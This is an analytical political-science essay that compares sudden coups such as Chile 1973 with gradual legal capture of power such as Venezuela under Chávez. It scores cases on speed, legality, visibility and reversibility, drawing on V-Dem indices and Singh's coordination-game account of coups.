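# Speed, legality, visibility and reversibility: how coups differ from gradual capture of power, and whether AI changes the pattern

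## What speed, legality, visibility and reversibility mean

A power grab is any attempt by a person or small group to gain more control of a state than its rules are meant to allow. Political scientists usually sort power grabs into sudden, illegal ones and slow, technically legal ones. Chile in 1973 is a standard example of the first kind, and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez is a standard example of the second.

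On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces bombed the presidential palace in Santiago and overthrew President Salvador Allende, elected three years earlier. A junta of four commanders took over that evening and soon closed Congress. One of them, General Augusto Pinochet, ruled until March 1990.

Hugo Chávez led a failed coup as an army officer in 1992, then won Venezuela's presidency in a free election in December 1998. Within a year of his taking office, an elected assembly had drafted a new constitution and voters had approved it. In 2004 his majority in the legislature enlarged the supreme court and filled the new seats, and in 2009 voters abolished presidential term limits in a referendum. Chávez died in office in 2013, and his chosen successor, Nicolás Maduro, took over.

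Lührmann and Lindberg (2018), in *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, measure Chile and Venezuela on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Chile's score fell from 0.71 to 0.07 within two calendar years. Venezuela's fell from 0.80 to 0.36 between 1999 and 2016, the last year in their data.

The usual name for this contrast, "abrupt versus gradual", combines four questions: how fast power moved, whether the law allowed it, who could see it happening, and whether anyone could undo it. Lührmann and Lindberg combine the first three when they describe present-day declines as gradual, legal and clandestine. That may well be true of most recent cases, but gradual change isn't necessarily legal or hidden. A network of bribed officials, for example, can take ten years to capture power and break the law every week. To find out whether the four answers tend to go together, we have to score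 each one separately.

### The kinds of power grab

A coup is a sudden, illegal attempt by elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive. The elites need not be soldiers, and the attempt need not kill anyone. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, also require the attempt to be overt, which keeps mere plots and rumours out of their dataset.

A self-coup is a sudden, illegal move by a sitting leader against the institutions that check him or her, as when President Alberto Fujimori of Peru suspended the constitution in 1992. Executive aggrandizement is slower. An elected leader weakens those checks step by step, mostly through institutional means, without suspending democratic institutions. The term comes from Bermeo (2016). *On Democratic Backsliding* distinguishes aggrandizement from every kind of coup by its slower pace and by the fact that the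 executive stays in place. The second criterion doesn't quite work, because the executive also stays in place in a self-coup. A self-coup differs from aggrandizement in being faster and openly illegal. Incumbent takeover is a broader term for any expansion of power driven by a sitting leader, including both of these, in a democracy or an autocracy.

State capture is control of public decisions by a private network that works through bribes, appointments or contracts. The network may never hold office.

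Autocratization means a substantial, sustained decline in a country's democratic institutions, whatever caused it. Coups and aggrandizement both produce it, as does foreign conquest. Lührmann and Lindberg's list of declines that began in democracies includes the Netherlands and Norway under German occupation in 1940.

### What V-Dem measures

Most of the numbers in this field come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. According to its *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025 and has more than 4,200 contributing experts.

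V-Dem typically asks five experts for each country and year to answer questions that take judgement, such as whether a legislature ever uses its legal right to investigate the executive. Anyone can look up whether that right exists. Some experts grade more harshly than others, so V-Dem also has experts score invented countries and has some of them score several real ones. A statistical model uses the overlaps to estimate how each expert interprets the scale and how reliable each one is. It then produces a best estimate and a range that contains 68 percent of the probability.

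The Electoral Democracy Index, the one that Lührmann and Lindberg use, has five parts, each running from 0 to 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S), and freedom of expression with alternative sources of information (X). Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the formula, which averages a product and a weighted sum:

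$$EDI = \tfrac{1}{2}(O \times C \times A \times S \times X) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{O}{8} + \tfrac{C}{4} + \tfrac{A}{4} + \tfrac{S}{8} + \tfrac{X}{4}\right)$$

One weak part sharply lowers the product, while in the sum, strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. A country with 0.9 on all five parts scores about 0.75. If a junta abolishes elected office and changes nothing else, O and the product both drop to zero, and the score falls to 0.39. If an elected leader lowers each part from 0.9 to 0.8, the score falls to 0.56. Real juntas usually weaken other parts too, which is why Chile ended at 0.07.

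A companion measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, adds individual liberties, the rule of law, and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. A decline can look faster on one index than on the other. For the United States, V-Dem recorded a fall of 0.18 on the liberal index and 0.10 on the electoral index between 2024 and 2025. Part of the difference arises because V-Dem rescores its election questions only in election years.

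Neither index measures legality. Coppedge and colleagues base scores mainly on practice where it differs from the law, so a lawful loss of press freedom lowers the score as much as an unlawful loss of the same size. The indices also don't record who gained control.

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust expert ratings. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) compared expert-coded measures with objective indicators and found different recent trends. They considered whether coders are biased or leaders have turned to subtler methods. They could not rule out that democracy is eroding only in ways that take judgement to detect, but held that existing evidence does not justify that claim. V-Dem's own researchers have looked for undue pessimism among its coders and report finding none. The dispute matters much more for gradual capture than for coups, because the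 abolition of elections shows up on any measure.

### Speed

Speed covers three durations. Preparation runs from the first serious planning to the first act that takes power. Execution runs from that act to de facto control, which is the practical ability to have orders carried out and to block other people's orders, whoever holds the office. Consolidation runs from then until opponents have no realistic way to win back control through ordinary institutions.

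The word "fast" is best used only for the execution of a takeover. A workable scale counts anything under a month as fast, anything over a year as slow, and anything in between as intermediate. A takeover can be executed quickly but never consolidated. The Soviet plotters of August 1991, for example, deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful once its perpetrators have held power for seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

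The start of a slow takeover, by contrast, is hard to date. Lührmann and Lindberg date Turkey's decline under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan from 2005, because they count an episode as starting when the index drops by 0.01 in one year. A threshold of 0.02 would have moved the start to 2011, while some scholars they cite see autocratic tactics as early as 2002. Depending on the start date, the takeover had lasted between five and fourteen years by 2016. A drop of 0.01 is also small compared with V-Dem's own uncertainty range, which for the United States in 2025 ran from 0.69 to 0.79.

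They address this problem by using the maximum annual depletion rate, which is the largest loss in any single year as a percentage of the whole scale. This rate does not depend much on the start date. But because the index is yearly, it cannot show whether a fast takeover took one day or six months.

### Legality

The most obvious test of legality is whether the constitution and statutes in force at the time permitted each step. Their text may not settle the matter. Emergency powers, for example, give the executive extra authority in a declared crisis, but the law can permit the declaration while leaving open whether the crisis is real.

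Courts decide whether an act is legal, but their rulings carry weight only while they remain independent. In Turkey, Bermeo reports, constitutional changes in 2010 let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law then gave the justice minister power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. A Turkish ruling from 2015 is therefore much weaker evidence about legality than one from 2009, even if its reasoning is sound.

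People who seize power can also legalise their position afterwards, through an amnesty, a new constitution or an election held on their terms. Frank Bainimarama seized power in Fiji in 2006, ruled by decree for more than seven years, and won the 2014 election with 59 percent of the vote. The election gave him a lawful claim to govern from then on, but it did not make the coup lawful. Almost any successful usurper can obtain this kind of approval, so it should be recorded but not counted towards the score.

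A takeover is lawful if the written law and the independent courts both permit it. It is unlawful if the written law plainly forbids it and no independent court has ruled otherwise. It is contested if the written law does not address it or conflicts with an independent court's ruling.

### Visibility

A takeover can be visible in some respects and hidden in others. Sometimes the act is public but one of the actors is hidden. Iranians overthrew Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953, but Powell and Thyne doubt that the coup would have happened without the CIA's influence. In other cases, the act and the actors are visible but the aim is unclear. The general who led Haiti's 1991 coup called it "a correction of the democratic process", but the coupmakers never held the elections they had promised.

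Executive aggrandizement usually hides little except its aim. Erdoğan's government passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years, according to Bermeo, and laws are public. When scholars call such a process clandestine, they generally mean that few people can tell what the steps add up to, which makes resistance harder even when the steps themselves are not secret. State capture by bribery can hide the steps as well as the aim.

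Visibility also depends on who is looking and when. Accomplices, the people whose knowing help a power grab needs and who could therefore refuse or betray it, may see a plan months before anyone else. The natural standard is what an attentive member of the public could have known while the plan was being carried out. By that standard, the act, the actor and the aim are each rated open, partly hidden or hidden.

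### Reversibility

Speed, legality and visibility describe the act of taking power, while reversibility depends on what happens afterwards. An observer in Santiago on 12 September 1973, the day after the coup, could already tell that the seizure had been quick and illegal, but could only guess how long the junta would last. The only disciplined way to make that guess was to look at similar cases and work out what share of them opponents had undone within, say, ten years.

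Deciding which cases are similar takes judgement. Chile's coup can be grouped with other Latin American military coups of its period, with all coups, or with all collapses of long-standing democracies, and the answer may depend on the group chosen. The outcome of a single case doesn't show how reversible a takeover was either, because a regime that falls when its leader dies young may still have been hard to remove.

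"Undone" also needs a definition. In *Episodes of regime transformation*, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues distinguish democracies that decline and then recover from those that decline and settle at a lower level. V-Dem calls an episode of autocratization a U-turn if renewed democratization follows closely and is linked to it. Some cases are still unfinished when the data end, and counting them as permanent would make slow takeovers look harder to undo than they are.

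Reversibility can mean how often people undo a coup or a gradual capture of power, or how much undoing it takes in lives, money, time and concessions to the outgoing rulers. Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, returned to office in 1994, but only through a costly six-month international intervention. In South Korea in 2017, mass protests pushed parliament into impeaching the president, which by Lührmann and Lindberg's account was enough to stop an ongoing decline. Both count as reversals, but Haiti's required far more. Bermeo describes the current mix of backsliding as "more easily reversible" than the old one, which could mean either that it is reversed more often or that reversing it takes less.

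### Chile and Venezuela scored

| | Chile, 1973 | Venezuela, from 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Months | Years |
| Execution | One day: fast | Years: slow |
| Consolidation | Years | Overlaps with execution |
| Text of the law | Forbade it | Silent on the main step |
| Independent courts | No ruling permitted it | Allowed the main step |
| Legality granted afterwards | Constitution of 1980 | Constitution of 1999 |
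| Act | Open | Open |
| Actor | Open, foreign support partly hidden | Open |
| Aim | Partly hidden | Partly hidden |
| Frequency of reversal | Estimate from similar coups | Estimate from similar elected leaders |
| Cost of reversal | High | High so far |

Several of these entries are open to argument. "Unlawful" seems safe for the Chilean coup. Its defenders cite an August 1973 resolution in which the Chamber of Deputies accused Allende of breaking the constitution, but that resolution gave the army no power to remove him. Removing a president required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and his opponents did not have the votes. The entry for the actor is less certain. A US Senate committee documented covert American funding of Allende's opponents, though only in 1975, and whether that makes an actor "hidden" depends on whether foreign funders count as well as the forces that carried out the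 coup. As for the aim, the junta promised to restore the country's broken institutions but set no date.

Venezuela is the hardest case in the table to classify by legality. The constitution of 1961 contained no procedure for calling a constituent assembly, but the supreme court allowed a referendum on the question in January 1999. Chávez had not yet taken office, so he can hardly have controlled the judges. Because an independent court approved a step the constitution did not provide for, the case counts as contested under the rule above. Lührmann and Lindberg code it as legal access to power followed by a major extension beyond what the existing legal framework envisaged. Fujimori's Peru gets the same code, although he carried out a self-coup and Venezuela's voters approved their new constitution. This is a good reason to classify how a leader reached office separately from whether he acted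 lawfully once there.

The label "slow" is also less certain than it looks. Chávez replaced the constitution within eleven months of taking office, and if he gained de facto control at the same time, the speed of execution was intermediate. The index suggests a long decline with at least one sharp drop. Venezuela's largest one-year fall was 0.12, over a quarter of its total loss, compared with 0.04 for Hungary between 2006 and 2015. Chávez had also campaigned on a new constitution, so much of his aim was public, though nobody can establish whether he already meant to rule indefinitely.

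Venezuela's gradual capture has so far been harder to reverse than Chile's coup, contrary to the expectation that the gradual case is the milder one. Chileans voted Pinochet out in a 1988 plebiscite under the constitution he had imposed, and an elected president took office in 1990. By then the dictatorship had lasted more than sixteen years and left thousands of people dead or disappeared, and the settlement kept Pinochet in command of the army until 1998. In Venezuela, the reversal is still incomplete. Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuela's Democratic Transition Has 7% Progress* (2026) describes a tracker, Installing Democracy, that breaks a potential transition into milestones with verifiable indicators. Its reading was 7 percent in September 2026, twenty-seven years after Chávez took office.

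## The view that speed and illegality go together

The strongest argument that coups and gradual capture each have a characteristic speed, legality and visibility is that these traits are causally linked. Openly breaking the law forces people to finish before their opponents can organise. People who work through the law have to wait for votes and rulings, but they can take that time because no single step alarms enough people to stop them.

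### Bermeo's six types

Bermeo divides democratic backsliding, the state-led weakening or elimination of democratic institutions, into six types. Three have become rarer since the Cold War: classic coups, executive coups (her name for self-coups by elected leaders) and blatant fraud on election day. All three are quick and plainly illegal. Executive coups are especially useful evidence that speed and illegality go together, because elected leaders also have a slow, lawful route. Soldiers have no lawful way to remove a president, so they may use quick, illegal methods only because they have no alternative. Elected leaders who chose to suspend the constitution did it, in Bermeo's words, "in one swift sweep".

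Executive aggrandizement and strategic election manipulation have become more common. Strategic manipulation means tilting an election long before polling day, for example by packing the electoral commission, keeping rivals off the ballot or spending government money on the incumbent's campaign. It rarely breaks the law in an obvious way.

The sixth type, the promissory coup, removes an elected government in the name of democracy and promises early elections. By Bermeo's count, such coups made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards. Coupmakers often failed to keep the promise. Honduras voted five months after its 2009 coup, but Pakistan waited more than six years after its 1999 coup. A promissory coup is as fast and illegal as any other, and only the justification has changed. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, describes the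 same shift in the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022). Earlier juntas often argued openly that soldiers govern better than civilians, whereas recent ones tend to deny that a coup has taken place. Singh can't tell whether coupmakers believe what they say, even after interviewing some of them for six hours. But they make these excuses when they are strongest, which suggests that they expect open illegality to harm them.

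### The legal façade

Lührmann and Lindberg give a historical version of the argument. Sudden breakdowns dominated the 1960s and 1970s, but the present wave of autocratization, the third since 1900 by their count, mainly affects democracies and proceeds by gradual setbacks behind a legal façade. They attribute the change to the consequences of being caught. Obviously stolen elections have set off mass protests, and donors often make aid conditional on multiparty elections. When President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to accept defeat in the 2016 election, neighbouring countries sent troops and forced him into exile. Other leaders learn from such cases and choose tactics that look less risky.

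The argument depends only on a façade of legality, meaning that each step looks lawful enough that nobody can point to a clear breach. It is therefore compatible with a leader breaking the law in small or disputable ways.

Foreign penalties also fall mainly on open breaches of the law. Bermeo cites strong evidence that aid sanctions after illegal ousters have reduced the number of coups. Singh says in Glimpse from the Globe's *Seizing Power* that regional organisations still condemn coups but are less willing to criticise incumbents who violate electoral rules to stay in office. But the penalty for coups has weakened since Bermeo wrote. Singh argued in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that the norm against coups had eroded and would probably keep weakening. When the United States cut off aid to Sudan after a coup, Gulf states stepped in as patrons. If the penalty keeps weakening, plotters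 will have less reason to make their coups look legal, but they will still have to act quickly because their most dangerous opponents are at home.

### Why an open breach has to be quick

Most people who dislike a power grab won't resist it alone. *Lesson 8*, a game-theory course text, gives a simplified version of the economist Timur Kuran's model of protest. In this version, everyone in a large population wants the regime to fall, and they all know that a big enough protest would bring it down but a small one would get its members jailed or killed. Each person's best choice therefore depends on how many others they expect to turn out. People join if they expect a large crowd and otherwise stay at home, so turnout matches what people expected.

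An event can move people from silence to protest if everybody sees it and knows that others have seen it too. Tanks outside parliament can have this effect, and so can a decree suspending the constitution, because people can recognise the breach without legal training. The act that takes power is therefore also a signal to resist, so plotters have to gain de facto control before their opponents can organise.

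Singh doubts that the public has much influence on whether a coup succeeds. He spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten Ghanaian coup attempts, and he reported in Good Authority, a political science website, that conspirators gave very little thought to how the population would react. Most attempts were over before civilians could mobilise. In his statistical analysis, coups were no less likely to succeed against governments that he presumed to be popular, such as democracies or governments with fast-growing economies. These findings don't show that the public would be irrelevant in a slow coup, because public opinion will appear to have no effect when plotters finish within hours, even if it might have mattered over a month.

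### Coups as coordination games

The opponents who matter most in those hours are other officers. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh used his interviews and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 to study why about half of them failed. Older theories treat a coup either as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as an election among officers, which the more popular side wins. Singh treats it as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing and so backs whichever side they expect to win.

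In a hypothetical example, two officers each command a regiment in the capital on the morning of a coup. Officer A wants the coup to succeed and Officer B wants the government to survive, but both would rather end up on the same side than fight each other. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first.

| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins the coup** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
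| **A stays loyal** | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

Game theorists call this structure the "battle of the sexes", and Singh builds his theory on it, as Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's review *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. If both officers join, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both stay loyal. The outcome therefore depends on what each expects the other to do, rather than on their preferences.

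Let $p$ be the probability B assigns to A joining. Joining gives B an expected payoff of $4p$, and staying loyal gives $6(1-p)$, so B joins if $p$ is above 0.6. By the same reasoning, A joins if he thinks the chance of B joining is above 0.4.

Now suppose that a split between the regiments would start a civil war, and lower the payoff for a split from 0 to −20. B joins if

$$4p - 20(1-p) > 6(1-p) - 20p$$

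which simplifies to $p > 0.52$. A's threshold becomes 0.48. The two men still want opposite outcomes, but each now does little more than guess which way the other will go. Singh's interviewees described something similar. Some said that they had backed the side that seemed to be winning, although they preferred the other, because they didn't want to drag the country into bloodshed.

The example also shows why plotters try to make success look certain. If at dawn each officer puts the chance of the other joining at 30 percent, both stay loyal and the coup fails. If a broadcast raises both estimates to 70 percent, both join, including B, who wanted the government to survive. The plotters may have been bluffing when they announced that the army had joined them, but the broadcast made the announcement true. A private message to B would work less well, because B would not know whether A had received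 one too. Singh made this point about the Venezuelan opposition's attempt to win over soldiers through Twitter, in an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019). A broadcast lets each officer know that everyone else has heard it too, but tweets spread too slowly to do that, and "coups happen in hours".

Plotters need to move quickly because the impression that a coup will succeed is fragile. Each hour that the president remains free to speak, or that an expected regiment fails to appear, gives officers a reason to think success less likely. Once a few of them hold back, the others have more reason to do the same.

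Two failed coups support Singh's account. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters had the senior commanders and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who led the resistance. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that Singh attributes their failure to a campaign by Yeltsin's side that portrayed them as feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey them and called off the attack on parliament. The second case is Chávez's 1992 coup, which Singh thinks had wide support in the army but failed because its leaders broadcast a garbled message.

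Singh's critics question how much the broadcast matters. In Ghana in 1967, one of his own cases, the plotters controlled the message, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway. Rabinowitz reads this as loyalty prevailing over messaging. Orbach objects that seven of the eight cases Singh studied in depth come from Ghana, and that ideology can decide whom officers are willing to follow. In Tokyo in February 1936, senior generals wavered over a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered them to suppress it, and then nobody important would support the rebels. Orbach's example shows that expectations don't come only from broadcasts, since Japanese officers knew that their colleagues would obey the emperor. The Tokyo case still fits the claim that officers avoid the losing side, but the Ghanaian arrests are harder to reconcile with that claim.

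Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is a better test of the link with speed. The plotters seized a major television station and announced they were in charge, but they failed to capture President Erdoğan, who addressed the country through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer make a coup's success look certain in a country with many channels, and that Singh underrates street protest. If he is right, plotters have even less time than before, because their opponents can coordinate faster.

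### Why lawful capture is slow and can happen in the open

An elected leader who works through the law doesn't force officers to choose a side. The chain of command stays the same, and soldiers, police and civil servants go along with the change by doing their usual jobs. Nobody has to guess who will win, so the leader doesn't need a sudden show of strength.

The leader does need time. President Rafael Correa of Ecuador, one of Bermeo's main examples, began in 2007 with a referendum in which 82 percent of voters approved electing an assembly to write a new constitution. In 2008, 64 percent approved the resulting text, which allowed amendments by a two-thirds vote of the legislature. His party won 73 percent of the legislature's seats in 2013, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. That vote could not have happened much earlier, because Correa needed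 both the 2008 amendment rule and the seats won in 2013. But the assembly also sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its functions, which shows that a mostly gradual capture can include a sudden break.

Small steps are also hard to rally against. Bermeo observes that changes to district boundaries or voter registration seem too technical to bring crowds onto the streets, and that a government can dismiss protesting judges and journalists as special interests. Slow slides towards authoritarianism often lack a "bright spark" to set off protest. Suppose a protest succeeds only if 30 percent of citizens join it. A leader who takes ten measures in one day, each of which angers a different tenth of the population, angers everybody at once. If the leader spreads them over ten years and people protest only at the measure that hurts them, no protest ever exceeds 10 percent.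 Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, similarly argue from sixteen cases in Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions, though they give equal weight to polarization and to the ruler's control of the legislature.

Foreign governments also find it hard to object. Established democracies often change their election and media laws, so an outsider can rarely prove that a particular change has a sinister purpose. Pressure against a law passed by an elected legislature looks like an attack on sovereignty.

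Resistance may also have been weak because leaders like Correa were popular. Bermeo notes that aggrandizement happens where a majority in favour of it is already forming. Turkey allows a partial check, since the same president faced much the same opposition parties during both gradual aggrandizement and a coup. Those parties had been unable to stop a decade of court-packing and media laws, yet they united against the 2016 coup within hours, as we would expect if an open breach makes coordination easier. But they may also have reacted faster because they had more to lose. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) point out that competitive elections gave the parties a reason to prefer Erdoğan's government to an uncertain future under the army.

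### What should be rare if the view is right

If these causes are as strong as the view requires, fast lawful power grabs and slow illegal ones should both be rare and unstable.

To take power both quickly and lawfully, a leader would need legislatures, courts or voters to approve the change in under a month, and they seldom act that fast unless the leader already controls them. Even if the change went through, it would alert opponents much as a coup does, while independent judges and legislators could still undo it. The leader would then have to retreat or break the law openly. Emergency powers are the obvious possible exception, because the law allows leaders to act quickly under them.

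A slow illegal power grab would give opponents more than a year to coordinate against an open breach, and officers would see that the outcome wasn't settled. It should therefore collapse, turn into a quick coup or acquire legal cover. Concealment might prevent this, because people can't coordinate against a breach they don't know about. To rule out slow illegal grabs altogether, a defender of the view has to assume that such secrets come out within a year or so. That assumption is the weakest part of the case, because the argument about coordination doesn't support it.

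Fast legal takeovers and slow illegal ones are supposed to be both rare and unstable, and these two claims need separate tests. Many examples of either kind would count directly against the view. If there were only a few examples and they lasted for decades, speed and illegality would still usually go together. But resistance could not be the reason, since these regimes would have survived the conditions that are supposed to bring them down.

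## The view that the dimensions vary separately

The argument for treating speed, legality and visibility as separate starts with how scholars define what they study. By definition, coups are fast and illegal, and executive aggrandizement is slow and mostly lawful. If scholars collect only cases that fit one of these two definitions, the traits will seem to belong together whether or not they usually do.

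Powell and Thyne's dataset shows how this selection works. They merged fourteen earlier datasets and excluded about 810 events that did not meet their definition of a coup, including 45 because the attempt to remove the leader was legal, 52 because the sitting leader was seizing power, and 167 because nobody had openly tried to take control. These exclusions make sense in a study of coups, and most of the 167 were plots or rumours, not successful secret takeovers. But the 457 attempts in the final dataset can't be used to estimate how often power grabs are illegal or open, because the dataset includes only events that were both.

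### How the meaning of "coup" changed

The French scholar Gabriel Naudé made the term *coup d'état* famous with a book dated 1639. He used it for "bold and extraordinary acts that princes are forced to undertake", against ordinary law but for the general good. One of his examples was the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572, in which French Catholics killed thousands of Protestants. Naudé praised it as a legitimate and necessary act by France's rulers, according to *The Machiavellian Apology of Gabriel Naudé to the Saint Bartholomew's Massacre*. A coup did not have to be quick, since people also applied the term to Louis XIII's campaign against the Protestants of La Rochelle, which ended in 1628 after a siege of more than a year.

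In *Forum*, a collection of essays on how to define coups, Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) contrast this early sense, in which princes acted to preserve their authority, with the modern one, in which coupmakers act to remove a ruler. This contrast is a little too simple. *Gabriel Naudé* (1989), a chapter in a book on Machiavelli's influence, points out that Naudé also counted usurpations and palace revolts as coups, along with the founding of Rome and the laws of Moses.

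However, Cherrier (2022), in *Naissance d'une notion*, dates a shift in the main sense of "coup" to the end of the eighteenth century, when writers began to apply the word to people who did not already hold power. A sovereign could claim to stand above ordinary law, but these people could not, so "coup" came to mean an act that was always illegal and of doubtful legitimacy. The older sense survived in nineteenth-century France, where "coup" covered both General Malet's attempt to oust Napoleon in 1812 and the dissolution of the National Assembly in 1851 by Louis-Napoleon, who was already president.

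This history shows that people have grouped power grabs in more than one way. It is weak evidence about the power grabs themselves, since a word's meaning can change while the things it names stay the same.

### The dispute over the definition

Political scientists still disagree about which features make something a coup. Powell and colleagues list twelve definitions published between 1962 and 2019. Three mention illegality or irregularity, three mention suddenness or set a time limit, two require the attempt to be overt, and five require soldiers, police or other security forces to take part. None of the twelve requires speed, illegality and openness together.

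Illegality does not appear in any of the twelve before 2003. Marsteintredet and Malamud (2019), in *Coup with Adjectives*, explain that earlier scholars took it for granted because they were mostly comparing military coups with other illegal attacks on governments, often in countries with little rule of law. It became important once Latin American legislatures began removing presidents by impeachment. Marsteintredet and Malamud want to keep illegality in the definition because otherwise nobody could tell a coup from an impeachment. But they concede that every way of deciding what was legal has problems. When the Honduran army removed President Manuel Zelaya in 2009, for example, the country's supreme court declared the removal lawful.

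The African Union's 2007 charter on democracy includes any constitutional amendment that infringes the principles of democratic change of government in its list of "unconstitutional" changes of government. A leader could therefore follow domestic law at every step and still violate the charter. Mwita Chacha, in the *Forum* collection, finds that the African Union has been much less forceful against leaders who overstay than against coups.

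Marsteintredet and Malamud leave speed out of their definition, although *coup* literally means a blow. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, also omits speed. Its definition has only three elements: a perpetrator from within the state, the chief executive as the target, and illegal tactics. At the other extreme, one of the twelve definitions requires the attempt to take less than seven days.

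One argument for including civilian plotters in the definition of a coup is that excluding them would distort the success rate. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win enough support in the army. Powell and Thyne point out that a definition that required plotters to be soldiers would miss failures like his and overstate how often coups succeed.

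The contributors to *Forum* disagreed about whether the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 was a coup attempt, partly over who the target of a coup has to be. Powell and Ben Hammou argue that the usual definitions of a coup don't fit, because they require an attack on the incumbent and Donald Trump was still president. Drew Kinney calls the attack a civilian-led coup attempt because its aim was to hold on to executive authority. He cites a Syrian coup attempt in July 1963 whose participants were also mostly civilians.

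Whether a takeover is called a coup affects how people and governments respond to it. Erica De Bruin, another contributor, describes survey experiments in Egypt, Tunisia and Algeria in which people were less willing to support the military removal of a president if the researchers called it a coup. US law restricts aid after a coup but not after other interference with democracy. The African Union declined to call the Zimbabwean army's removal of Robert Mugabe in 2017 a coup, but it suspended Sudan when the army overthrew Omar al-Bashir in 2019. If penalties depend on the label, they don't reliably depend on whether the takeover was illegal, which weakens one of the supposed reasons for leaders to prefer lawful methods.

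### The eight combinations

If speed, legality and visibility can each take two values, there are eight combinations. In the table below, "fast" again means under a month and "slow" means over a year. A case is hidden if, at the time, the public could not have known about much of the act or who was behind it. A hidden aim alone isn't enough, because almost every power grab has one.

| | Open | Hidden |
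|---|---|---|
| **Fast and lawful** | India, 1975 | No clear case |
| **Fast and unlawful** | Chile, 1973 | No clear case |
| **Slow and lawful** | Hungary, from 2010 | No clear case |
| **Slow and unlawful** | Venezuela, 2014–21 | South Africa, 2009–18 |

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi of India used emergency powers, and Hungary's Viktor Orbán used a two-thirds majority in parliament. In South Africa, the Gupta family, business associates of President Jacob Zuma, gained influence over appointments and state contracts.

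Several of these placements can be disputed. Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba, in *Forum*, put Nicolás Maduro's consolidation of power in Venezuela in a grey area between constitutional and unconstitutional. This report counts it as unlawful because the court that approved his main steps was no longer independent. Fast, lawful cases are also hard to classify. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence, then dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. Powell and Thyne describe his moves as within the constitution's rules, but also say that once in office he tried to seize more control than it allowed.

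Three of the table's four cells for hidden takeovers are empty. Defenders of this view can reply that historians never learn of the most successful secret takeovers, and that coup datasets include only overt attempts. Both points are fair, but the cells would also be empty if such takeovers never happened. The table is therefore much better evidence that speed and legality vary separately than that either varies separately from visibility.

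Even a full table would show only that each combination is possible. Suppose that 45 out of 50 fast power grabs are unlawful, but only 5 out of 50 slow ones are. All four combinations would exist, but learning that a power grab was fast would raise the chance that it was unlawful from 50 to 90 percent. Smith and Borba sort interference with democracy by whether it removes or keeps a leader and by how constitutional it is. They find an example for each of the six cells and infer that democratic legitimacy is "uncorrelated with constitutionality", but six chosen examples can't establish that because they don't show how common each combination is.

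Existing terms cover half of the table. "Coup" and "self-coup" refer to fast, unlawful, open seizures of power, and "executive aggrandizement" refers to slow, lawful, open ones. "State capture" covers both slow, hidden cells, because a private network can work through lawful appointments as well as bribes. No established term covers a fast, lawful power grab, whether open or hidden. A slow, unlawful, open grab also lacks a term, as does a fast, unlawful one that stays hidden after it succeeds.

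Writers have tried to fill these gaps by adding adjectives, such as "constitutional coup", "judicial coup" and "slow-motion coup". Marsteintredet and Malamud counted such phrases in Google Books and found that in Spanish they became more common as coups became rarer, with a correlation of −0.41 since 1949. They attribute this to prevalence-induced concept change, a psychological effect in which people stretch a category when its usual members become scarce. Because the existing terms left gaps, writers may also, or instead, have been describing real events that had no name.

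### What would break the links

The argument that an openly illegal power grab must be quick depends on a race between the people taking power and their opponents. Let $D$ be the number of days the takeover needs, $H$ the number of days before opponents discover it, and $T$ the number of days they then need to organise. In this simple model, the takeover succeeds if

$$D < H + T$$

When the breach is open, $H$ is zero. If it also shocks opponents into uniting quickly, $T$ is small, so $D$ must be small too. A slow illegal power grab can succeed only if $H$ or $T$ is large.

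Secrecy makes $H$ large. If bribing a legislature takes three years and opponents would need two months to organise, the bribery has to stay secret for at least two years and ten months. Treating $H$ as fixed, as the model does, overstates the plotters' chances of success, because a longer operation gives people more opportunities to discover it.

$T$ is large when opponents can see what is happening but cannot block it. They may have no soldiers, no independent court and too few votes, or they may have the numbers but doubt that anyone else will act. If everyone sees an open breach go unopposed, they conclude that resistance is hopeless.

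The link between lawfulness and slowness depends on how long legal procedure takes. A constitution that requires two votes with an election in between sets a minimum of months or years for $D$. One that lets a president declare an emergency without anyone else's approval cuts the minimum to hours. But a fast, lawful takeover lasts only if the law also delays review by judges and legislators until the leader controls them, or restricts what they can review.

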